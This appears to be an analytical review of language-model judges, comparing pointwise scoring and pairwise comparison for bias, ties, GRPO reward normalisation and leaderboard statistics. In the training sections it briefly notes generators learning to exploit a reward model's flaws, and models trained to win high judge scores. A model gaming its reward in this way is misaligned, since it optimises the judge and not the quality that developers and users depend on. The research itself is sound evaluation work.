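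In Tripathi and colleagues' second dataset, the correct verdict is known. They adapted 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction-following, so that each contains a question and three formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. A program can check whether a response follows these instructions. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed all three, then versions with a distractor added. Tripathi and colleagues prompted the judges to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

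| Ties (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 84.6 | 93.2 | 86.5 | 88.0 |
| Comparisons | 2.4 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

The separate scores look much better here, but this test can't distinguish a careful judge from an inattentive one. Every response deserved a 7, so a judge that gave everything a 7 without reading it would have tied on 100% of pairs.

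The pairwise figures may also exaggerate the strength of the judges' preferences. A comparison counted as a tie only when the judge chose the tie option. Suppose a judge picks the first response with a probability of 0.80 in one order and 0.79 in the other. It has almost no preference between the responses, but its combined probabilities still favour one of them.

It is also unclear how the separate scores could tie so often. Tripathi and colleagues define a tie as identical scores, but they say they weighted the scores by probability, and two different texts almost never get the same weighted score. If a judge puts 97% of its probability on 7 and 3% on 6 for one response, and 96% and 4% for the other, the scores are 6.97 and 6.96. Tie rates of 85% to 93% therefore suggest that the researchers rounded the scores or used the most probable digit, but they don't say which.

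Rounding can hide a judge's bias. Suppose the preferred response has a weighted score of 6.95 and the other has 6.62, and an assertive rewrite raises the second to 6.98. The second response now scores higher than the first. After rounding, all three scores are 7, and the judge appears unaffected by the change in tone. Unrounded scores should produce fewer ties, but they might therefore also produce more of these reversals.

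The same effect could account for the whole gap on MT-Bench if the flip rates there used rounded scores and counted ties as non-flips. Separate scores would need about 26 more flips per 100 pairs to match comparisons. Tied pairs are close, so a finer score might flip in, say, 60% of them. A tie rate of 43% would then be enough to close the gap (0.43 × 0.60 ≈ 0.26), and Girrbach and colleagues found tie rates of 23% to 48% with written scores from 1 to 10. The flip rates and tie rates therefore don't rule out insensitivity.

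### Making the worse response more assertive

A better test uses pairs in which one response is worse. Tripathi and colleagues had GPT-4 write responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, and then made only those responses more assertive. The two large judges evaluated each faulty response against one that followed every instruction. A judge was accurate if it ranked the faulty response lower.

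Without the assertive tone, both formats identified the better response, especially when the other response broke several instructions. With the tone added, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the faulty response broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of separate scores hardly changed.

This result answers the extreme form of the objection. A judge that gave every response a 7 would never have ranked the better response higher, or would have been right half the time if the researchers broke ties at random. The result is also evidence that judges give style more weight when they compare responses. If they had applied the same weights in both formats, a broken instruction that outweighed tone in separate scores should have outweighed it in comparisons too.

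But the result shows only that the bonus for an assertive tone is smaller than the penalty for a broken instruction, not that separate scores are free of bias. If a response loses 2 points for breaking an instruction and gains 0.5 for its tone, it still comes out 1.5 points behind, and accuracy stays the same. The same half-point would put the worse of two responses ahead if their true scores differed by 0.3. Separate scores also tend to tie on pairs with small differences in quality.

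The criterion also favours pointwise scoring, because a judge can count paragraphs and look for keywords in one response without seeing another. Hsee's account predicts that comparison is more useful for qualities such as thoroughness. The experiment also covered only one distractor, and all the judges were open models from 2024.

### Shifts in model rankings

Tripathi and colleagues also asked whether a developer could raise a model's position on a leaderboard by changing its tone. They ranked the six models on MT-Bench using Elo, a chess rating system that scores each player from wins and losses. When responses were scored separately, they counted the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. They then had another model make the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, and ranked all six again.

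The edited models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) rose considerably in the ranking from comparisons. The shifts were smaller in the ranking from separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that developers could exploit comparisons to climb a leaderboard without improving their models' answers.

However, the paper lists GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 as the low-ranked models in the ranking from separate scores. GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so a ranking that places it below Alpaca-13B is badly wrong. If the list is accurate, the ranking may have been stable partly because it had little to do with quality. The researchers also edited different models in the two rankings, so the sizes of the shifts aren't directly comparable.

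### Ordinary and adversarial test sets

Jeong and colleagues measured accuracy against human preferences, so an insensitive judge couldn't score well. This addresses the objection more directly than measuring flip rates does. Their judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest.

The adversarial pairs were 319 examples from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one response in each pair follows the instruction and the other only looks good. One instruction is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better response describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The other lists several examples, including self-driving cars, voice assistants and fraud detection, instead of giving one. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench and from 358 chat examples in RewardBench.

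On LLMBar and RewardBench, the pointwise judges' scores were expected values, which almost never tie, and the human labels had no ties. The table shows accuracy on both benchmarks.

| Judge | Adversarial, scoring (%) | Adversarial, comparing (%) | Ordinary, scoring (%) | Ordinary, comparing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 88.6 | 95.8 |
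| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 91.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 93.9 |

Every judge did better on the adversarial pairs when it scored each response on its own, but comparing the two responses worked better on the ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, where the pointwise judges gave whole-number scores and could score both responses the same, comparing led by 5 to 17 points.

On the adversarial examples, GPT-3.5 was right only 36% of the time when it compared responses, so the deceptive response misled it more often than not. When it scored them separately, it was right 52% of the time, which is about chance. This improvement may only mean that GPT-3.5 couldn't tell the two responses apart when it scored them separately.

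That explanation doesn't work for the stronger judges. Insensitivity and random noise both pull accuracy towards 50%, so they can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. That judge must have given the instruction more weight, relative to surface appeal, when it read each response alone. This is the best evidence from text evaluation for the hypothesis. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o, whose 2-point gain on 319 pairs could be due to chance.

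Which format is better overall depends on how common adversarial pairs are. With GPT-4o-mini, scoring gains 10.0 points on adversarial pairs and loses 4.2 on ordinary ones, so the two formats perform equally well when about 30% of pairs are adversarial. With GPT-4o, that share is about 66%. Few evaluation sets contain that many by accident, though a model trained to get high scores from its judge may produce them.

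### Separate reasoning before the comparison

To find out why comparisons went wrong, Jeong and colleagues also had a pairwise judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but gave it too little weight and chose that response anyway.

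Their remedy, PRePair, keeps the comparison but moves the reasoning out of it:

1. The judge reads each response alone and writes an analysis of it.
2. The judge then sees both responses with both analyses and chooses the better one.

In the example above, GPT-3.5 chose the long list when it evaluated both responses together, because the list was "broader and more comprehensive". When it evaluated the list alone, it criticized the list because the instruction was to give a single example.

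On the adversarial pairs, PRePair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o barely improved, from 85.9% to 86.2%. (For Llama 3.1 8B, one table in the paper gives an increase from 48.6% to 70.8%, but another puts the starting point at 61.4%.)

Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote the same two analyses while seeing both responses. GPT-3.5 then scored only 37.6% and GPT-4o-mini 68.7%. The writing format and the kind of final choice were the same in both versions, so almost all the benefit for these two models came from hiding the other response during the analysis. Hiding it made no difference for GPT-4o.

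On MT-Bench, PRePair scored between 3.1 points below and 0.7 points above plain comparison. It beat separate scoring by a wide margin with every judge except GPT-4o-mini, where it led by 2.4 points. PRePair needs one extra call to analyze each response, but a developer can reuse that analysis whenever the response appears in another pair.

### Evidence from newer judges

The closest follow-up with newer judges is *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), which tested six judges of speech quality, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and a trained reward model. Five of the six can compare clips, and five can score them separately.

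In one experiment, the researchers raised the volume of 80 synthetic clips by 6 decibels and changed nothing else. All five pairwise judges preferred the louder clip, with an average preference of 0.58, where 0.5 means no preference. Only one pointwise judge gave the louder clips significantly higher scores, by 0.09 points on a 5-point scale. A judge called SQ-LLM gave the louder and quieter clips identical scores when it rated them separately, but preferred the louder ones 0.59 to 0.41 when it compared them.

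In a second experiment, each pair of clips expressed the same meaning in a short sentence and a fuller one. The pairwise judges preferred the fuller sentence at a rate of 0.71. Human listeners preferred it at a rate of 0.55, which wasn't significantly different from chance. Adding silence to the short clip or repeating it didn't make the judges prefer it, so length alone didn't explain their preference. Separate scores showed no consistent preference for the fuller sentence.

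Part of this difference clearly arises because pointwise scores can miss small changes. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, a judge called UniSRM gave it the same score in 86% of cases. In direct comparisons, it rejected the padded clip almost every time, so it could detect the silence even though its whole-number scores usually didn't reflect it. The trained reward model, whose scores can take any value, did give padded clips lower scores. Huo and colleagues describe comparison as a way to expose small differences, including irrelevant ones, and recommend reporting both formats. None of these experiments varied speech quality and an irrelevant feature together, so they can't show whether comparison gave irrelevant features more weight relative to quality.

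In one contrary result, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clips 0.59 points higher on a 10-point scale when they had half a second of silence added at each end, but showed no preference for them in comparisons. Most of those comparisons were ties, so a small preference could have gone undetected.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 pairwise judges of text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011. They contrast this with the much stronger preference for long answers reported in 2023. Correlations this close to zero are surprising, because even an unbiased judge's choices should correlate with length if better answers tend to be longer. The study used existing responses instead of rewriting them, and it didn't test scoring responses separately,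 so it can't show whether the gap between formats has closed.

Human judgments don't always fit the hypothesis either. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2024) found cases in which annotators rated the denser response higher but preferred the more accurate one when they compared the two. A 2024 study of deliberate manipulation found that language-model judges' pointwise scores were easier to inflate than their comparative verdicts.

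## Pointwise scores as rewards in training

When a developer uses a judge to pick the best of several responses, a wrong score leads to one bad pick. Errors do more harm in training, because the model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly.

Many current training methods build on GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, one step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of n responses, often between 8 and 24.
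2. The judge scores each response separately, which gives the rewards r₁, …, rₙ.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into a group-relative advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r), where sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The push is proportional to the advantage.

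Adding a constant to every reward in the group shifts the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. A judge that scores every response two points too high therefore trains the model exactly as an accurate judge would. For the same reason, it doesn't matter that the level of a Bradley-Terry model's scores on each prompt is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the advantages unchanged.

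Here are three groups of four responses:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.75 | 3.03 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

The model learns nothing from the first group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The second and third groups have identical advantages, although the best response in the third is seven points ahead and the best in the second only one. **Ties remove the training signal, and dividing by the spread discards the size of a difference.**

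The one-point lead may also be due to chance. In Yagubyan's test, repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a judge could easily give one of four equally good answers a 9. The model would then learn from that answer as if it were the only good one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, so the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the scores are 8 and 9 or 1 and 9.

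### How much signal ties remove

The coarsest reward is a checker's verdict of right or wrong. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), each starting model attempted every mathematics problem 16 times and every coding problem 8 times before training. Problems that the model always or never solved were dropped, because responses that all get the same reward have zero advantage. This removed about 54% of the mathematics problems and 52% of the coding problems for the 7-billion-parameter model, and about 62% of each for the 32-billion-parameter model.

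A judge with a longer scale can still produce many ties. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two language-model judges on descriptions of landing attempts, using the task's own reward as the reference. The stronger judge, Flash, gave a 9 to 731 descriptions and a 0 to 274. Half the pairs of descriptions within each training checkpoint had equal scores. When Flash ranked the descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied. Its rankings were 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the weaker judge's, but its scores were 1.8 points less accurate. Switching to a better judge can therefore make the rewards worse if many of its scores are tied.

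### Small differences at full strength

Finer scores can break ties within a group, but they can also magnify tiny differences in training. If the judge's expected values are 7.99, 8.00, 8.00 and 8.01, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of a hundredth of a point has as much effect as a difference of several points would. A tie-breaker that is barely better than chance is still a small gain in best-of-n selection, but in training it produces a full-sized update.

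Random errors of this kind partly cancel over many prompts, but systematic ones don't. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.05 points for bullet points, and four otherwise equal answers score 8.00, 8.00, 8.05 and 8.05. The advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, as they would be if the last two answers were right and the others wrong. If this happens on many prompts, the model learns to use bullet points.

Researchers who train image generators have run into this problem. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes how a pointwise reward model gives nearly identical scores to the images in a group, normalisation magnifies the gaps, and the generator learns to exploit the reward model's flaws. The paper calls this "illusory advantage". *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that two widely used image reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give very similar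 scores to images made from the same prompt. The generator's scores then keep rising slightly while its images get worse.

One option is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes. The advantage is then the reward minus the group's mean. The best response gets an advantage of 0.75 in a group scored 8, 8, 8, 9 and 5.25 in a group scored 2, 2, 2, 9, so the larger improvement counts seven times as much.

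The proposal came from work with right-or-wrong rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the weight on a small improvement is then 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 when p is 50%, 3.3 when p is 10% and 10 when p is 1%. Without the division, it is 1 at every level of difficulty.

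However, leaving out the division assumes that a point from the judge means the same on every prompt. If the judge uses the whole scale for poems and only 7 to 9 for code, the poems will dominate training. A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch contained only the last two groups in the table, its standard deviation would be 3.12, and the best responses in the two groups would get advantages of 0.24 and 1.68.

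### Compressed scores

A trained reward model can also give good and bad responses nearly the same score. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to score explanations of why one sentence does or doesn't follow from another. The models score one explanation at a time. Each item had five explanations, from a good one written by a person down to nonsense. A model trained by regression gave one item's five explanations 0.51, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. A model trained with ListNet, a loss that compares the scores of a whole list at once, gave them 0.91, 0.71, 0.52, 0.32 and 0.13.

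The researchers then used the reward models to train a generator with PPO, an older algorithm that subtracts a learned prediction of the reward instead of the group's mean.

| Reward model's training loss | Spread of scores relative to the labels | PPO steps to converge | Quality (out of 5) | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.089 | did not converge | 2.9 | 34 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18 |
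| ListNet | 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9 |

The failure can't be due only to the narrow range of the regression scores, which Bailleux and colleagues blame, because multiplying the scores by 26 would make their range as wide as ListNet's. GRPO's normalisation rescales scores automatically. Applied to the five regression scores above, it gives advantages of 1.03, 1.03, 0.17, −0.69 and −1.54, fairly close to ListNet's 1.42, 0.70, 0.01, −0.72 and −1.41. But rescaling can't correct a wrong order. The regression scores had a rank correlation of only 0.51 with the labels, compared with 0.92 for ListNet, and this would hurt training under either algorithm.

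ListNet may also look better here than it would elsewhere. Templates produced the four lower levels of explanation, and several larger models trained with ListNet ranked the test items perfectly. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model can learn from whole lists and then score responses one by one. This avoids the compression without having to compare responses during the generator's training.

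Language models that write out a judgment compress scores differently. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one to reason about a single response and then label its quality, and used the probability of the positive label as the score. This probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%, because the written reasoning had usually determined the label before the model produced it. Explanations similarly sharpened the score distributions in Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests.

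These percentages cover all responses together, so they don't show how often responses to the same prompt got the same score. Two answers with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.99 fall in the same band, but GRPO would still give them different advantages. The percentages also don't show whether that gap reflects quality or the wording of the judge's reasoning.

### Rewards from counted wins

Wang and colleagues propose using the judge only to compare responses, and they try two ways of turning its verdicts into rewards:

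- With self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in the group, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. A further step removes cycles by overruling the verdicts with the least support.
- With anchor-guided ranking, the judge compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses that another model wrote before training. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors the response beats.

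They tested both new methods on Llama 3.1 8B with groups of eight responses and eight anchors. One baseline was a conventional Bradley-Terry reward model. The other used the same generative judge as the new methods but compared each response with a single reference answer from the model in training. Its reward was the probability that the response was better than the reference.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter reward models when the trained model reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. WildBench scores each answer separately, and MATH-500 checks final answers.

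| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard v2 (%) | WildBench | MATH-500 (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Bradley-Terry score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Probability of beating one reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Wins against eight anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |

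Counting wins gave clearly better results, including on the two tests that don't compare answers. Repeating each comparison eight times and taking a majority vote raised the anchor method's score to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

The experiment is weaker evidence against pointwise rewards than it looks. Its only pointwise judge is the Bradley-Terry model, which was trained on preferences alone, while the generative judge was also trained on people's written reasons for them. That extra information may explain part of the gap between the second row and the last two. Wang and colleagues didn't train a model with the pointwise generative judge whose probabilities clustered at the extremes.

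The last three rows use the same judge, so they allow a better comparison of the rewards. To check whether the gain came from running the judge more often, Wang and colleagues gave the single-reference baseline the same number of calls to the smaller 3-billion-parameter judge and averaged the resulting probabilities. The baseline reached 30.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for anchors.

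A likely reason is that comparison with a single opponent can't separate two responses that both beat it easily. If two answers have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.98 of beating one reference, repeating the comparison adds little information. Against eight anchors of varying quality, one answer might win five times and the other seven.

The anchors stay fixed throughout, like the baseline answer in *SCAN*, so a response's reward doesn't depend on which other responses the model sampled. The best result in the table therefore doesn't require comparing the sampled responses with one another.

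Wins within the group do depend on the rivals, and they preserve even less information about the size of differences than normalised scores do. If eight responses have a clear order, they win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and their advantages always run from 1.53 to −1.53. Eight nearly identical responses therefore get the same advantages as eight that range from excellent to useless. When the verdicts are consistent, win counts reflect only rank, although Wang and colleagues argue that they reflect the size of the gap between two responses.

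*GOPO* (2026) uses a reward model to score each response separately, then replaces the scores with their ranks. This discards the size of the differences between scores, which may be worthwhile if the scores measured it badly. Throughout training, GOPO's models got higher rewards than models trained with ordinary GRPO, on both training prompts and new ones. Those rewards came from the same reward model used in training, so they don't by themselves show that the responses were better.

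### Ranking the group in one call

A listwise judge can rank a whole group of responses in one call. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, used one to train a model that answers questions about images. When the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, the model increasingly gave correct answers that its reasoning didn't support. In one example, it derived x = −11 but gave the correct answer, 10.

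To reward better reasoning, the method has a judge read all the correct responses to a question together and sort them into tiers. Each response gets one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier. The method divides this total by the number of other correct responses, then subtracts the average score for the group. If A is best, B and C tie, and D is last, the results are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding these to the 1 point for a correct answer gives rewards of 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while wrong answers get 0.

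In the pointwise version, the same judge separately scored the reasoning in each response from 0 to 1. The table shows average results on five benchmarks, including results for a trained reward model that checked each reasoning step. The last column counts only correct answers that the reasoning supports.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Correct but unsupported (%) | Correct and supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
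| Before training | 49.0 | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Correct answer only | 53.6 | 6.2 | 47.4 |
| With step-by-step reward model | 49.1 | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| With separate scores | 53.8 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| With group ranking | 55.9 | 1.2 | 54.7 |

Scoring responses separately gained 4.9 points over the correct-answer reward, about two-thirds of the 7.3 points that ranking gained. It also removed nearly as many unsupported answers as ranking did. Most of the remaining difference is in how many answers were correct, and over half of it comes from one benchmark, WeMath, where ranking reached 70.8% and separate scoring 63.8%.

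Other differences between the two versions could explain the lead. The ranking prompt included the reference answer, but the pointwise prompt didn't. The pointwise version, as the paper defines it, also added the judge's score to the reward for wrong answers. A wrong answer with tidy reasoning could therefore receive 0.8, close to the 1.2 for a right answer with poor reasoning.

Jia and colleagues suggest that ranking works better because its rewards are more stable. They ran both methods four times on the same eight responses to each of 500 questions. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with separate scores and 0.016 with ranking.

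Lower variance helps only if the real differences between responses don't shrink along with the noise. If a judge put every response in the same tier, the rewards would have zero variance and teach the model nothing. Wrong answers may also have lowered the measured variance, because the ranking method always gives them a ranking reward of 0. If 40% of the responses were wrong and the average included them, the variance among the ranked responses would be 0.016/0.6, or about 0.027, which is no lower than with separate scores. The paper says the average covers the full sampled set but doesn't give the share of wrong answers.

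The method for turning tiers into rewards made little difference. Four versions scored between 53.2% and 54.7% on the paper's main measure, all above the 52.3% for separate scores.

### What separate scoring saves

The strongest practical argument for pointwise rewards is that they cost less than pairwise ones, and the saving recurs on every prompt. For a group of 24 responses, scoring takes 24 calls and comparing every pair takes 276. Anchors reduce the number only if there are few of them. With eight responses and eight anchors, Wang and colleagues' anchor method needs 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs needs 28. (It still trained faster, which the number of comparisons can't explain.)

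Ranking a group of responses takes only one judge call, but the judge can't start until the whole group is ready, and the responses may be spread over several machines. *AffectOmni* (2026) asks its judge for relative scores because separate scores tended to cluster, so it first has to collect every candidate from all its processors in one place.

A pointwise judge can start scoring as soon as the first responses are finished. Suppose a training step has ten batches, each taking 6 seconds to generate and 4 to score. Scoring each batch while the model generates the next takes 64 seconds in total, compared with 100 seconds if generation and scoring never overlap.

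Pointwise scores also show whether training is working. If the average score rises from 5 to 7, the model has improved in the judge's estimation. When a judge instead compares every pair in a group of eight responses, the average number of wins is always 3.5, however good the responses become. Group-relative advantages can't show improvement either, because they always average zero, but with a pointwise judge the original scores are still available.

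### Learning from pairs and scoring alone

Bradley-Terry reward models learn from pairs of responses but score each response on its own. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to judges that write out their reasoning. Its Thinking Reward Model (TRM) is a 9-billion-parameter judge for generated and edited images. For each image, TRM writes a list of criteria that fit the request, answers yes or no to each, and gives a score from 0 to 10.

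It first learned this procedure from about 48,000 annotated examples. A second stage used about 4,000 pairs of images with a known preference:

1. TRM evaluates each image eight times, without seeing the other one.
2. An evaluation of the better image earns a reward if its score is higher than the other image's average score by more than a set margin.
3. An evaluation of the worse image earns a reward if its score is lower than the better image's average by more than the same margin.

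For example, suppose the better image averages 7.0, the worse one averages 6.8, and the margin is zero. An evaluation that gives the better image 7.2 earns the reward, and one that gives it 6.5 doesn't.

Bai and colleagues first tried a Bradley-Terry reward, which keeps growing as the gap between the two images' scores widens. This pushed scores towards the ends of the scale. On a scale that stops at 10, many good images eventually get the same score, which brings back the ties. The new reward stops growing once the gap exceeds the margin, so training doesn't push TRM to exaggerate small differences.

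On MMRB2, a benchmark of generated images, the original model gave both images in a pair the same score 56.6% of the time, and TRM did so 20.7% of the time. With ties counted as half right, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.9%, though the first stage alone had reached 62.8%. The original model's accuracy was 64.5% in what appears to be a direct comparison of the two images. The training therefore brought separate scoring about level with comparison on this benchmark.

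But when the same base model compared pairs of edited images, reversing their order changed its preference in 54.7% of pairs. A generator trained on those preferences would often receive opposite rewards for the same two images. Larger models were more consistent, though a 72-billion-parameter model still changed its preference in 25.5% of pairs.

TRM did improve the image generators that trained on its scores:

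| Generator | GenEval, before / after | DPG-Bench, before / after | TIIF long prompts, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.86 / 0.89 | 85.07 / 86.60 | 75.62 / 81.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 / 0.73 | 83.84 / 85.28 | 74.82 / 81.38 |
| SD3.5-M | 0.66 / 0.72 | 84.24 / 86.23 | 72.81 / 76.15 |

All three benchmarks test how well a picture matches its prompt. On BAGEL, an existing method called AlphaGRPO reached 78.10 on the long prompts, about three points below TRM. For BAGEL and SD3.5-M, Bai and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so groups with tiny differences didn't automatically get full-sized updates. They didn't train any of these generators on pairwise rewards, so the results show that separate scores can work well but don't show whether they work better than comparisons.

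Bai and colleagues also trained the same image editor with TRM and with EditScore, a pointwise reward model eight times its size. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with TRM and 50.5% with EditScore. They see the wider spread as a more useful training signal, but the trained editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, 4.52 with TRM and 4.51 with EditScore, up from 4.30. Normalisation may explain why, since halving every difference in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. A narrower spread is harmful only if the judge's noise doesn't shrink with it.

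*RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) takes a similar approach to text. Its judge learns to score each response against a rubric so that the scores agree with human preferences between pairs. The trained judge then scores each response separately for GRPO. It can also score a set of responses, with the best and worst forming a preference pair for training methods that learn from comparisons.

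## Pointwise scoring as a baseline in evaluation studies

Researchers who propose a new way of judging usually try to beat pointwise scoring first. Pointwise scoring doesn't compare responses, so they can use it to evaluate a single model. Adding another model takes one call per prompt and leaves the existing scores unchanged. The scores can also be averaged into one figure per model for a leaderboard.

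These advantages last only while the judge model stays the same. If its developer retires it or the researchers switch to a better one, the researchers have to score every response again, because they can't mix old and new scores in one table.

### Single-answer grading in MT-Bench

The best-known early example is MT-Bench, a chatbot test introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, and each question has a follow-up. For example, a model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. In single-answer grading, the paper's term for pointwise scoring, a language model reads one model's answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

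GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This figure describes GPT-4 as a judge in general, so it isn't evidence for single-answer grading specifically.

Zheng and colleagues noted that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may change more than comparisons do under a new judge. The high tie rates in later studies support the first concern. The second matters less for comparing models, unless the new judge is more generous to some of them than to others.

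They also found that GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to a math problem it could solve itself. In pairwise tests on ten problems, each judged with the answers in both orders, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3. A judge reading a single answer can be misled in the same way, and a pointwise prompt can also include a reference solution.

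### When a difference between averages means something

Suppose that model A averages 8.1 on MT-Bench's 80 questions and model B averages 7.9. To find out whether the gap could be chance, we subtract B's score from A's on each question. The 80 differences have a mean of 0.2. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the standard error of the mean is

1.5 / √80 ≈ 0.17

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. The scores therefore don't separate the two models.

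Subtracting the two models' scores question by question removes whatever makes a question easy or hard for both. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of 2 across questions, treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give a standard error of √(2²/80 + 2²/80) ≈ 0.32, almost twice as large as with pairing. Each question and its follow-up belong to the same conversation, so it is safer to average their scores before calculating the error than to count them as separate samples.

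An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 would require about 440 questions. With 80 questions, the true difference would have to be about 0.47 for the same chance of detection.

Scoring the same answers repeatedly reduces the standard error less than adding questions does. If each score contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, as in Yagubyan's test, noise accounts for 0.72 of the variance of 2.25 in the differences. Scoring every answer twice lowers the standard error from 0.17 to 0.15, and unlimited repeats would lower it only to 0.14. Scoring 160 questions once each takes as many judge calls as scoring every answer twice and lowers the standard error to 0.12, but the models have to answer 80 more questions.

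Neither more questions nor more repeats will correct a judge that favours one model.

*SCAN* ranks models on 3,343 prompts, using a scale from 100 to 300. GPT-OSS-120B came first with 242.24 and Qwen3-32B second with 241.13, but the leaderboard gives no margins of error. The gap of 1.11 would be statistically significant only if the per-prompt differences between the two models had a standard deviation below about 33 points.

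Wang and colleagues also break the scores down by topic, with as few as 19 prompts for some topics. With the same standard deviation of 33, the standard error on 19 prompts would be 7.6 points, so two models would have to differ by about 15 points to be told apart. The top six models in the overall ranking are within 13 points of one another, so small differences in rank on a narrow topic could easily be chance.

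### From averages to a ranking of models

The order of the averages also has to match the order that people, or some other trusted reference, would give. Landesberg and Narayan's judge put 91% of pairs in the right order, measured against GPT-5's labels, but four of the ten pairs include a deliberately unhelpful configuration that should be easy to rank. If the judge always got those four right, it got about 85% of the others right.

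A newer study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), used human votes, but its five judges compared responses instead of scoring them. Each judged about 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems. The typical judge agreed only weakly with people on individual pairs, with a median κ of 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' rankings of whole systems matched the human ranking more closely. Of the 36 pairs of systems, the two best judges each ordered 2 differently from the human ranking, two others 6 each, and the worst 15. A random ranking would order about 18 differently.

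The improvement comes from averaging, which should help pointwise scores in the same way. Averaging didn't help the worst judge much, probably because that judge's errors favoured particular systems. The two cheap judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than the two larger Anthropic models did. A majority vote of all five judges got 4 pairs wrong, more than the best single judges did.

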